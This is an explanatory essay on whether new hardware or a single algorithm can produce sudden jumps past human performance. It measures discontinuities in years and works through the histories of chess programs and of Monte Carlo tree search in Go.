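# Can hardware or a single algorithm suddenly make human performance obsolete? The cases of Monte Carlo tree search and deep learning on GPUs

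## What counts as a sudden jump past human performance

Computer programs now outperform the best people at chess, the board game Go and a growing number of other tasks once used to measure human skill. In some of these fields, programs improved slowly for decades before they overtook any notable human. In others, much of the gain seems to have come within a few years of one new method or one cheaper kind of chip. One such method, Monte Carlo tree search, evaluates the moves in a game by playing out many simulated games, more of them for the promising moves. Another, deep learning, trains neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers. It spread once researchers ran it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built for many parallel arithmetic operations. Whether hardware or a single algorithm can suddenly make human performance obsolete depends partly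 on the history of these cases and partly on what "suddenly" and "obsolete" mean.

People who forecast AI care about suddenness because it affects how much warning we get. If programs climb steadily towards the level of human scientists, everyone can follow the trend, and governments and workers have years to prepare. A jump takes those years away. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the stakes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, or make a single release of a single system the event that matters. How much effort those scenarios deserve therefore depends on how likely jumps are. Fast progress is not necessarily a jump, because a trend can become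 too steep for anyone to react in time while every new result still lies on the curve.

### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' sense, is progress that arrives far earlier than the past trend predicts, and its size is a number of years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through an example. The last record in some field stands at 600 units, and records have been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later someone sets a record of 800, when the old trend would have led people to expect 610. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years really went by, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

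discontinuity = (new record − last record) / (past progress per year) − (years since the last record)

Because of the subtraction at the end, catching up after a stall does not count as a sudden jump, however dramatic it looks at the time. If the record of 800 had come after a century without any improvement, the formula would give 100 − 100 = 0.

AI Impacts reports discontinuities of at least 10 years, labeling those below 100 years "moderate" and the rest "large". These thresholds are round numbers, and the improvement needed to reach them varies widely between fields. A modest improvement can be a 100-year discontinuity where progress has nearly stopped, but where performance doubles every year, even a 10-year discontinuity requires a result about a thousand times better than the trend predicted. AI Impacts also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the new point clearly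 departs from an established trend, since a point in sparse or noisy data may be surprising only because nobody knew the trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, and reports ten events that produced discontinuities both large and robust.

Fitting the trend also takes judgment. The researchers normally choose between a linear and an exponential trend, lean towards exponential in doubtful cases, and average the rate of progress over whichever past period seems relevant. The choice of trend makes little difference in the example above. An increase of 2 units a year on 600 is a third of a percent, and at that compound rate the new record represents about 86 years of progress, which gives a discontinuity of 81 years. But for the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts found eleven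 moderate discontinuities using linear or exponential trends, and none using a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than an exponential one.

A new technology can also change the slope of a trend without lifting any point far above it, so someone who looks only for jumps can miss an important change. Land speed records show no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single straight-line trend, but the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

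### How the choice of metric makes or removes a jump

Suppose that a program for labeling photographs gets 80% of them wrong, and that better programs then halve the error rate every ten years, so that it stands at 10% after thirty years. One year later a new program gets only 2.5% wrong. The size of this (invented) advance depends on how one writes down the same results. Here are three ways, each with a straight-line trend:

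| Measure | Past progress | Gain in the last year | Years of past progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.3 percentage points a year | 7.5 points | 3 | 2 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | one halving every 10 years | two halvings | 20 | 19 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.29 a year | 30 | 103 | 102 years |

So, depending on the measure, the event is no discontinuity, a moderate one or a large one. AI Impacts usually treats upward-curving trends as exponential, which would bring the last row back to 19 years. That leaves less freedom in choosing a measure, but the plain error rate and its logarithm still give different results, and neither is the correct measure in general. The plain rate suits someone who loses a fixed amount with each mistake, while photographs per mistake suit someone who needs long runs without one.

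The choice of measure matters more in some cases than in others. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but they brought no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labeling contest in 2012, was not a ten-year discontinuity in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse, although the comparison rests on only two earlier years of results.

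There is a theoretical reason to expect fewer jumps in the measures that people pay for. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money need not jump even though bullet speed does.

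### Elo ratings and Go ranks

Chess has unusually good records of strength because its players carry ratings. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system that the international chess federation FIDE adopted in 1970. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score of a game between their holders:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

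Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76 and 400 gives 0.91. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half a point, so an expected score of 0.75 can mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws. After a game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was an upset. According to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, FIDE calculates from a fixed table, which the formula closely approximates.

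Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players. A program rated 3,000 on a list of programs that play each other is not necessarily 200 points stronger than a person rated 2,800 by FIDE. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), even the same programs' ratings from its controlled engine matches and from the playing site Lichess are not directly comparable.

*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimates that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year. At that pace, a ten-year discontinuity would put a program 500 points above the trend, enough to score about 0.95 points per game against a program on the trend.

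The same steady progress in Elo can look like a sudden jump in match results. Suppose a program starts at 1,200 points, gains 50 a year and plays a human champion rated 2,800. For 24 years it scores next to nothing, and even at 2,400 points its expected score is only 0.09 per game. Over the next 16 years its expected score climbs to 0.91, though it still gains 50 points a year. Elo ratings may also have an upper limit. Princeton CITP cites an estimate by Regan that DeepMind's AlphaZero, at perhaps 3,500 points, would score about 36% against perfect play, which would then be rated only about 100 points higher. Near such a limit, even a brilliant new method could produce only a small jump in Elo.

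Go ranks traditionally run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan, the top of the ordinary amateur scale. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra move that the weaker player gets at the start, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half of their games. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan with much smaller steps, spanning no more than two or three stones in total. A program that gains three amateur ranks has therefore improved by about the gap between the weakest and strongest professionals. Ranks also vary between countries. A 1 kyu has a 71% chance of beating a 2 kyu under the European federation's ratings and an 83% chance under the American association's.

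### The narrow-range argument

Scales like these make progress visible long before a program can challenge an expert. People without such a scale may not notice progress until late, and the independent writer Gwern Branwen uses this in *Complexity no Bar to AI* to explain why machines surprise observers. Gwern suggests that every level below the human range looks equally bad, so observers can't see a trend and their forecasts mostly reflect what they already believed. When a program enters the human range, they can suddenly judge it using their own expertise, and they are impressed. But the range is narrow in absolute terms, so a small objective gain takes the program past the top of it. People may still help the program a little for a few years, but after that it is far better than they are.

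As evidence that the human range is narrow, Gwern points to tests on which people differ little, such as reaction time or repeating digits backwards, where spans run from 3 to 7 digits. Even experts fall far enough short of perfection to leave plenty of room above them. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, found that top grandmasters blunder constantly by its standards. Except at their very best, they are lucky to choose its recommended move 55% of the time.

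A small advantage in each game also becomes a larger one over a match. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882, and the program Komodo had 3,358 in 2016, a gap of 476 points. The formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)), or about 0.94, and FIDE's official table (2023) gives 0.95. If every game ended in a win for one side, and the games were independent, Komodo would win a best-of-five match about 99.8% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a player with a lead of only 100 points would win 64% of games and about 75% of matches.

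Gwern describes the 0.94 as the share of games Komodo would win, which is not quite right, because a draw counts as half a win. A score of 0.94 could mean 94 wins and 6 losses in a hundred games, or 88 wins and 12 draws. With 88 wins and 12 draws, Carlsen could avoid losing a five-game match only by drawing every game, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. The point about accumulation still holds. A bigger reason to treat the calculation as an illustration is that human and engine ratings come from different pools.

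The sum does not establish that the human range is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts a chess beginner at around 800 points and a world champion at 2,800, so Komodo's lead over Carlsen was less than a quarter of the human range, and programs took decades to cross that range in both chess and Go. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued the opposite from biology. He pointed out that the brains of an average person and of Einstein are almost identical compared with those of a mouse and a chimpanzee, so a machine might go from average ability to Einstein's almost overnight. AI Impacts answers that similar designs can perform very differently. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that is no evidence of how hard the machine was to design, and harmful mutations could spread human ability over a wide range in the same way.

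Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he tried to reconcile it with the data. He suggested that evolution may have shaped brains for things other than chess, and that people may play it so inefficiently that the weakest players are close to as bad as possible. The range of human ability would then be wide in chess and narrow in tasks that come naturally. But he observed that driving ought to come naturally, and self-driving cars at the time still seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. AI Impacts concedes that its best-documented cases are board games.

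One half of Gwern's argument can be true without the other, since observers may well miss progress below the human range even where that range is wide. The arithmetic of Elo ratings also makes them more likely to be surprised. Public astonishment at a machine's victory is therefore poor evidence of a discontinuity.

### Four stages of obsolescence

"Obsolete" covers several different situations, and a machine can reach one of them long before the next:

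1. The machine beats typical experts.
2. The machine beats the best human.
3. A human helper no longer improves the machine's results.
4. Nobody employs people for the task any more.

Even the date when machines passed the best human depends on the measure. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating only in 2006, based on the records of a Swedish association that tests chess programs. Slate Star Codex recounts that for a long time after Deep Blue's win, teams of a person and a computer could do better than either alone. Gwern judged that by 2018 such teams no longer had any advantage.

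Machines may not replace workers at the same time as they surpass human performance. An employer may replace people with a machine that only matches typical workers, if it costs much less. A machine may also beat every specialist at one part of a job but be unable to do the rest. AI Impacts notes that a full replacement needs at least a minimal level of every skill the job involves, so the first cars that can safely drive themselves everywhere might already be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Until a machine has all the necessary skills, people can use its strengths and cover its weaknesses, as drivers do with computer navigation.

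### Hardware, algorithms and spending

Three things can raise a program's performance. Better hardware provides more computing per dollar. Better algorithms improve performance with the same amount of computing. Higher spending buys more machines or researchers at existing prices. The amount of computing behind a result is the computing budget multiplied by the computing each dollar buys, so it can increase greatly even if chips have not improved.

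Spending alone can produce a sudden jump in an area where nobody had tried before. AI Impacts gives the example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, whose number might rise sharply if one rich person took an interest, even with no improvement in marshmallow technology. A sudden record in a neglected area of AI may likewise reflect new spending rather than better technology.

Algorithms are a more plausible cause of real jumps than hardware, especially when there is a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power is already available for a method nobody has yet found or tried. Whoever finds the method can immediately run it at full strength on many machines. If the method is known and only the computing power is missing, performance should normally rise gradually as chips get cheaper. AI Impacts doubts that overhangs often lead to large jumps, because new software usually replaces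 software that was only slightly worse. It also argues that if extra hardware brought disproportionately large gains, developers would probably already have been using a lot of it.

Hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate because the better algorithm can depend on the machine and the size of the problem. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Gwern quotes, tested four ways of finding the shortest network that links a set of points. Knuth expected a newer method to win because it examined much of the data only half as often as the others. It did two to three times worse than an old one, mainly because each step had so much overhead. Such a method can go unused for years until problems and computers grow large enough to favor it. Hardware would then determine when the jump happened, even though its size came from the algorithm.

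## Chess: decades of gradual progress

Chess programs improved gradually enough that people could predict roughly when they would overtake the best players. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would defeat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 scored only one and a half points against him in six games. Programs earned their first ratings above 2,200, the usual mark of a master, in the early 1980s, and one passed 2,400 in 1988. In 1989 Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 but lost both of its games against Kasparov. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, which reports these results, gives Deep Thought's rating at the time as 2,552. Kasparov's rating later peaked at 2,851, so a forecaster who assumed gains of 50 points a year would have expected a machine to draw level around 1995, about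 two years before Deep Blue beat him in their 1997 match.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A classical chess program has two main parts, an evaluation function and a search. The evaluation function turns a position into a number by adding up weighted features:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x describes something about the position, and each w is the weight the programmers give it. A pawn typically counts for 1 point, a knight or bishop for 3, a rook for 5 and a queen for 9. Other terms cover features such as pawn structure and king safety. Deep Blue's function had 8,150 parameters. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017), its developers set them all by hand, with advice from grandmasters, rather than estimating them from game records.

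Such a sum can badly misjudge a position in which the queen is about to be captured, so the program also looks ahead. It generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on for a certain number of levels. It evaluates the positions at the bottom and works back up, taking the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. This procedure, called minimax, finds the best move assuming the opponent uses the same evaluation and makes no mistakes.

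Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose the program has found that its first move is worth 3 points against the best reply. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that limits that move's value to 2 points. The opponent can always choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 2, and the program can skip every other reply to it. The earlier the program looks at the strongest moves, the more it can skip.

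### How much faster hardware helps

A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so plain minimax needs 30 to 40 times as much work for each extra level. At best, alpha-beta reduces the total work to roughly its square root, which lowers the factor per level to about 6. Levy and Monroe Newborn likewise estimated that a program must run six times as fast to search one level deeper, and *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) uses their estimate to interpret the history of chess ratings.

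In the 1970s, Ken Thompson measured how much searching deeper improved play by having versions of the program Belle play each other at different depths. Between 1,400 and 2,000 Elo points, each extra level of depth added about 200 points, or about 77 points per doubling of speed. Above 2,000 points, each extra level added less.

Regan contrasts two forecasts from 1990 about how far deeper search would take chess machines. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the rest of the Deep Thought team projected a rating of 3,400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 levels. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

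Better software also let programs gain more depth from faster hardware. Regan attributes much of the software progress to two shortcuts. With late move reductions, a program searches only the most promising moves to full depth. With null moves, it lets one side move twice in a row, and if that side's position is still bad, the program can stop examining it. Late move reductions can cut the growth in work to less than a factor of 2 per extra level. At a factor of 2, a sixfold speed-up adds about two and a half levels instead of one, though the program searches them less thoroughly.

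### Deep Blue

IBM built Deep Blue for speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the 1997 machine as 30 general-purpose processors with 480 special chess chips. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position. The whole machine examined about 200 million positions a second, about a fifth of what the chips could have managed separately. Chess programs usually get less than the full benefit of extra processors.

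In slides for the chip conference Hot Chips, the designers warned that grandmasters learn from a computer's mistakes over a long match and exploit its weaknesses. So besides making the chip fast, they tried to put every evaluation term from the chess books onto it, along with terms for the known weaknesses of computers.

Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov in 1996, scoring 2 points out of 6. IBM upgraded it heavily, and in May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½. Regan used a later chess program to judge each move, converted the results into ratings, and found no jump in quality. Deep Blue's play was rated 2,915 in the match it lost and 2,850 in the match it won. Both estimates have margins of about 200 points, so its play may still have improved.

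More money could have bought a bigger jump. Hsu points out that the same kind of supercomputer existed with over 4,000 processors, so a buyer could have had a machine more than a hundred times as fast without better chips. The Deep Blue team estimated that each tenfold increase in speed added 200 Elo points. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would have added 400 points, or eight years of progress at 50 points a year. Diminishing returns would probably have reduced that, so even this purchase might not have produced a ten-year discontinuity.

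For several years after 1997, commercial programs and champions were nearly evenly matched. Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and Kasparov drew two shorter matches with programs in 2003. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, which ran on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament.

### The long trend

According to Grace, chess programs improved by around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. The evidence on causes is noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate among the year-end leaders on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018.

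Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute much more of the progress to hardware. In their data on programs from 1957 to 2019, strength rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points.

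This does not refute Grace's estimate. Methods improved over the same decades, so programs with more computing power usually had better software too, and some of the improvement attributed to computing power may have come from software. Separating the two effects requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

### The jump of 2008

The Swedish list shows how easily gains from hardware and software can be confused. Its top rating rose so sharply in 2008 that AI Impacts calculates a four-year discontinuity, which is small by AI Impacts' standards but conspicuous in such a regular series. The new leader was Deep Rybka 3, with 3,238 points on the list of September 26, according to ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*. But the association had also introduced new test machines with twice the processor speed, four cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system instead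 of a 32-bit one.

The Swedish list alone doesn't show how much of the jump came from the new program and how much from better hardware. Grace separates the two using other evidence. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when the machines changed, which gives a rough size for the hardware effect. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, kept their hardware the same and still showed large jumps when Rybka 3 appeared, though these were roughly 120 points smaller than the Swedish one. So the new program and the new machines both seem to have produced large gains.

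With a trend of 50 points a year, a four-year discontinuity in a single year is a jump of about 250 points. Subtracting the 120 points from hardware leaves 130, a discontinuity of one or two years. This correction is imperfect, because earlier changes of test machine had also contributed to the trend.

The other lists have their own problems. One of CCRL's organizers attributed some of its later jumps to changes in the rating method. The leading programs on CEGT's list all lost around 200 points at the same time in 2012, although old programs do not get weaker. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) calls the 2008 jump an artifact of the Swedish list and says that similar lists lack it, but Grace's data from CCRL and CEGT contradict that.

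### Old programs on new machines, and new ones on old

Testing programs on machines from different years separates the effects of hardware and software more cleanly. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, with less and less computing per move, and estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. The 2021 version uses direct measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors and moves the date to 1997. Programs running on ordinary computers of their own time reached that level only around 2006. A home computer was therefore already fast enough to match Kasparov in the year Deep Blue beat him, but the necessary software was about nine years away.

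This is a hardware overhang, but programmers closed it through a long series of small improvements rather than a jump. Even a clever programmer in 1997 might not have been able to write Stockfish 8. The AI researcher Paul Christiano notes in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) that some of the knowledge in modern programs comes from very large numbers of computer-played games. If producing that knowledge took more computing than anyone could afford in 1997, the experiment overstates the overhang.

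Hippke's results also show that a doubling of speed has no fixed value. Stockfish 8 started at 3,302 points with about 17.5 million positions per move. The first three halvings of computing cost it 62 points in total, while the last three, which left it with about 4,300 positions per move, cost 813. Here are several estimates, with the first three converted to points per doubling:

| Program and conditions | Elo points per doubling of speed |
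|---|---|
| Belle, between 1,400 and 2,000 points | 77 |
| Deep Blue team's planning rule | 60 |
| Many programs, 1957 to 2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | 73 |
| Stockfish 8, near 3,300 points (Hippke) | 14 |
| Stockfish 8, between 1,903 and 2,238 points (Hippke) | 335 |

The Stockfish figures are noisy because some steps are based on only 100 games. But the contrast between Belle and Stockfish at similar ratings is too large to be explained by noise. Belle's programmers wrote it for slow machines, and nobody tuned Stockfish to search a few thousand positions per move.

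Christiano explains why the reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine, makes the software gain look larger. Programmers improve software both by finding better methods and by adapting it to bigger computers. Running a new program on an old machine mainly measures the gain from better methods. Running an old program on a new machine also includes the gain from adaptation, because the old program wasn't designed for such a big computer.

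*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap could not be measured. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good consumer processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. Software therefore contributed the equivalent of five doublings of speed, compared with three from hardware.

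Hippke credits hardware with 30–50% of the progress, but the calculation seems to overstate its share. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computing. Hippke divides this by the gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in Stockfish's tests against itself. But both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they exclude the gain from faster hardware. Adding that gain to the total reduces hardware's share to between a quarter and a third. All the games were very fast, and longer ones might give a different split.

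### A neural network inside the old search

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network as an alternative to the evaluation function that experts had written by hand, though users at first had to switch it on. This type of network, called an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from the program's own evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search. Only parts of the network need updating after a typical move, so it runs well on ordinary processors, whereas AlphaZero and similar programs used larger networks and specialized chips.

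Stockfish with the network evaluated only about half as many positions a second as the version with the hand-written function, Chess.com's SamCopeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. In tests of 60,000 and 40,000 games, it came out 93 and 89 Elo points ahead.

That was one of the biggest changes of method in the history of chess programs, yet it improved play only about as much as a year of progress. Stockfish's developers estimate that the program gained about 80 points a year from 2016 to 2021, and even at the older rate of 50, the gain from the network equals less than two years of progress. The tests were also games between versions of Stockfish, which tend to exaggerate gains.

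The network's advantage grew with further work. The hand-written function was about 250 points behind by August 2023, when the developers removed it, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*. Progress since then has remained incremental. Stockfish 19, from 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor.

### Human partners and professional players

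Kasparov responded to defeat by proposing Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer. He and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). The idea was that a person guiding a machine would beat a machine alone. In eight large "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, players could use any computer help they liked.

Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from those tournaments with a similar number by programs alone in the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. The human-computer teams chose Stockfish's preferred move more often than the programs did and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their average error was slightly larger. The programs' lead on errors came from one series of long matches. Without that series, the teams had the smaller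 average error. On balance, this suggests that people still added something in 2008, but the teams may also have agreed with Stockfish more often because they consulted several programs.

Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the person in centaur chess often chose between programs that disagreed. According to the article, programs had for years been too strong for this choice to help. New kinds of program later made the choice worthwhile again, but by 2024 another program was making it.

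Some players thought that people could still help chess programs play better. *Talking modern correspondence chess*, published by ChessBase in 2018, argued that the strongest player in the world was still a person with a dedicated machine and an opening library refined over years. It predicted that AlphaZero would struggle to win even one game against such an opponent. But a team could fulfill that prediction by drawing every game, without being stronger than AlphaZero. Correspondence players also have far more time per move than a program in an ordinary match, so the comparison does not isolate the human contribution.

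The best test would be a long match between an engine and a human-engine team, with equal hardware and time. Without such a match, there is no firm date for when human help stopped being useful, but the freestyle results and Gwern's 2018 verdict suggest it was about 10 to 20 years after Deep Blue's win.

People still play chess for a living. In late November 2026, the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, began a 14-game title defense against Javokhir Sindarov in Geneva (Defector, *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion*, 2026). The match has a corporate sponsor, and grandmasters commentate on the official broadcast. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes the computer tools that accompany their commentary, including a move predictor and running estimates of each player's chances.

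Stronger programs have not replaced these players because the audience wants to watch people compete. Wilkenfeld describes in the magazine The New Atlantis how the chess world followed the 2018 human championship in London while much stronger programs played their own tournaments online. A title match is weak evidence about the incomes of lesser professionals, but it does show that demand for the best human players can last two decades after machines surpass them.

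## Go: Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 to 2015

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the best Go program needed a handicap of eleven stones, two more than the normal maximum, to beat young players, many of them training to become professionals. Programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in 2006, and by 2012 a program had beaten a 9-dan professional with a handicap of four stones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, by Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, records both results. Go is a better test than chess of whether a single algorithm can produce a jump, because a new search replaced the old one in Go within about two years, while chess programs kept the same basic search for half a century.

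### Why chess methods failed

Go players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture an opponent's group by filling the empty points around it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) gives a figure of about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess. Looking four turns ahead without pruning therefore means examining 1.6 billion sequences of moves in Go and 1.9 million in chess. A typical game lasts about 300 turns in Go and 57 in chess.

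An even bigger problem was that nobody could write a usable evaluation function. Counting the pieces gives a chess program a reasonable first estimate of who is ahead. In Go, the player with less territory often has the better strategic position, and a stone placed at the start can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best evaluation functions were only as accurate as a beginner's judgment.

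The number of possible moves only partly explains why Go was hard for computers. Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. Chess methods still did not produce a program that could outplay experienced players at 9×9 Go. A chess program can usually search until the captures are over and then evaluate a quiet position, but most Go positions are not quiet even when no capture is available.

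Programmers instead put as much Go knowledge into their programs as they could. A typical program had several thousand hand-made patterns, separate modules for capturing stones and keeping groups alive, and a very shallow search of the whole board. The best of these programs, such as David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, reached 6 kyu on KGS, an online server that rates programs by their games against people.

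### Judging a position by random games

An unfinished game of Go is hard to evaluate, but a finished one is easy to score. A program can therefore evaluate a position by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends, then scoring the result. One such playout carries almost no information, but if Black wins 70% of several thousand playouts after one move and 50% after another, the first move is probably better. The program needs only the rules and a ban on filling its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group safe from capture. Without this ban, the random players would keep destroying their own groups, and the playouts would never end.

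Bruce Abramson proposed judging positions this way in 1990 and tried it on a 6×6 version of the board game Othello (Bouzy and Helmstetter, 2004, *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*). The physicist Bernd Brügmann then applied the idea to Go in a program called Gobble. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) reports that Gobble reached about 25 kyu on a 9×9 board, somewhat better than a human beginner at 30 to 35 kyu. The basic version of Gobble needed three handicap stones to have a chance against a version of the program The Many Faces of Go rated 16 kyu.

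Gobble could not play enough random games to measure the value of moves accurately. Halving the error in an average takes four times as many playouts. Brügmann calculated that if results vary by 100 points, measuring a move's value to within one point takes about 10,000 playouts. Gobble usually had time for a few hundred. Brügmann also saw that a program could record how well a move did after particular earlier moves, instead of judging each move separately. With enough such detail, the method would become a full tree search, but this would have required far more playouts, so Brügmann postponed it. Other programmers took little interest in a method that played so much worse than classical programs. Coulom's slides for a 2007 talk, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, describe Brügmann's work as "not considered seriously".

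By the time Bouzy and Helmstetter took up the idea, a 2 GHz computer could play 7,000 to 10,000 random 9×9 games a second. Their two programs played about evenly with Indigo, a program with much more Go knowledge, but lost to the free classical program GNU Go by more than 30 points a game on average. Bouzy and Helmstetter also tried adding a small minimax tree, with one move for each side before the playouts began. Even with a shortcut to speed up the program, a game then took about two hours, and the program played slightly worse.

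Bouzy and Helmstetter offered a statistical explanation. Suppose that eleven moves are equally good and that the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the eleven estimates will be about 1.6 points too high on average, because picking the highest favors moves whose errors happen to be positive. Minimax then uses this inflated estimate as the value of the position. At the next level, the same bias occurs in the other player's favor, so a deeper search does not remove it.

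### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone combined noisy results more successfully in 2006. Coulom tested two ways of valuing a position by comparing them with the result of a search twice as long. After 128 playouts, the value of the best-looking move was too high by 37 points on average, whereas the average of all the playouts was too low by only 3. After 262,144 playouts, the value of the best-looking move was more accurate. Crazy Stone therefore shifts gradually from the average to the value of the best-looking move as playouts accumulate. It also gives most of its playouts to promising moves but never completely abandons the others. GCP, a contributor to the computer-Go mailing list, considered the handling of uncertain playout results to be the main breakthrough.

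MCTS programs keep a tree of positions in memory and record how many playouts have passed through each move and how many of them ended in a win. Gelly and colleagues divide each round of the search into four phases:

1. Descent: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it leaves the stored tree.
2. Playout: it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides.
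3. Update: it adds the result to the record of every move that it followed inside the tree.
4. Growth: it adds the first new position of the playout to the tree.

The program repeats this until its time runs out, and then usually plays the move that has had the most playouts.

During the descent, the program has to divide its playouts between moves that have done well and moves that it has hardly tried. A gambler faces the same problem when choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári adapted a solution to the gambler's problem for game trees in 2006. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds on trees), gives each move this score:

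score = w / n + c · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts the move has had, w is how many of them were wins for the player choosing the move, and N is the total number of playouts from the position. The constant c sets how strongly the program favors moves it has rarely tried. Suppose that c is 1 and the program has run 100 playouts from a position with three moves:

| Move | Wins and playouts | Win rate | Bonus for uncertainty | Score |
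|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, even though C has the worst record, because ten playouts are too few to rule it out. If C then loses four playouts in a row, its score drops to 0.86 and the program tries B. But if time ran out at this point, the program would play A.

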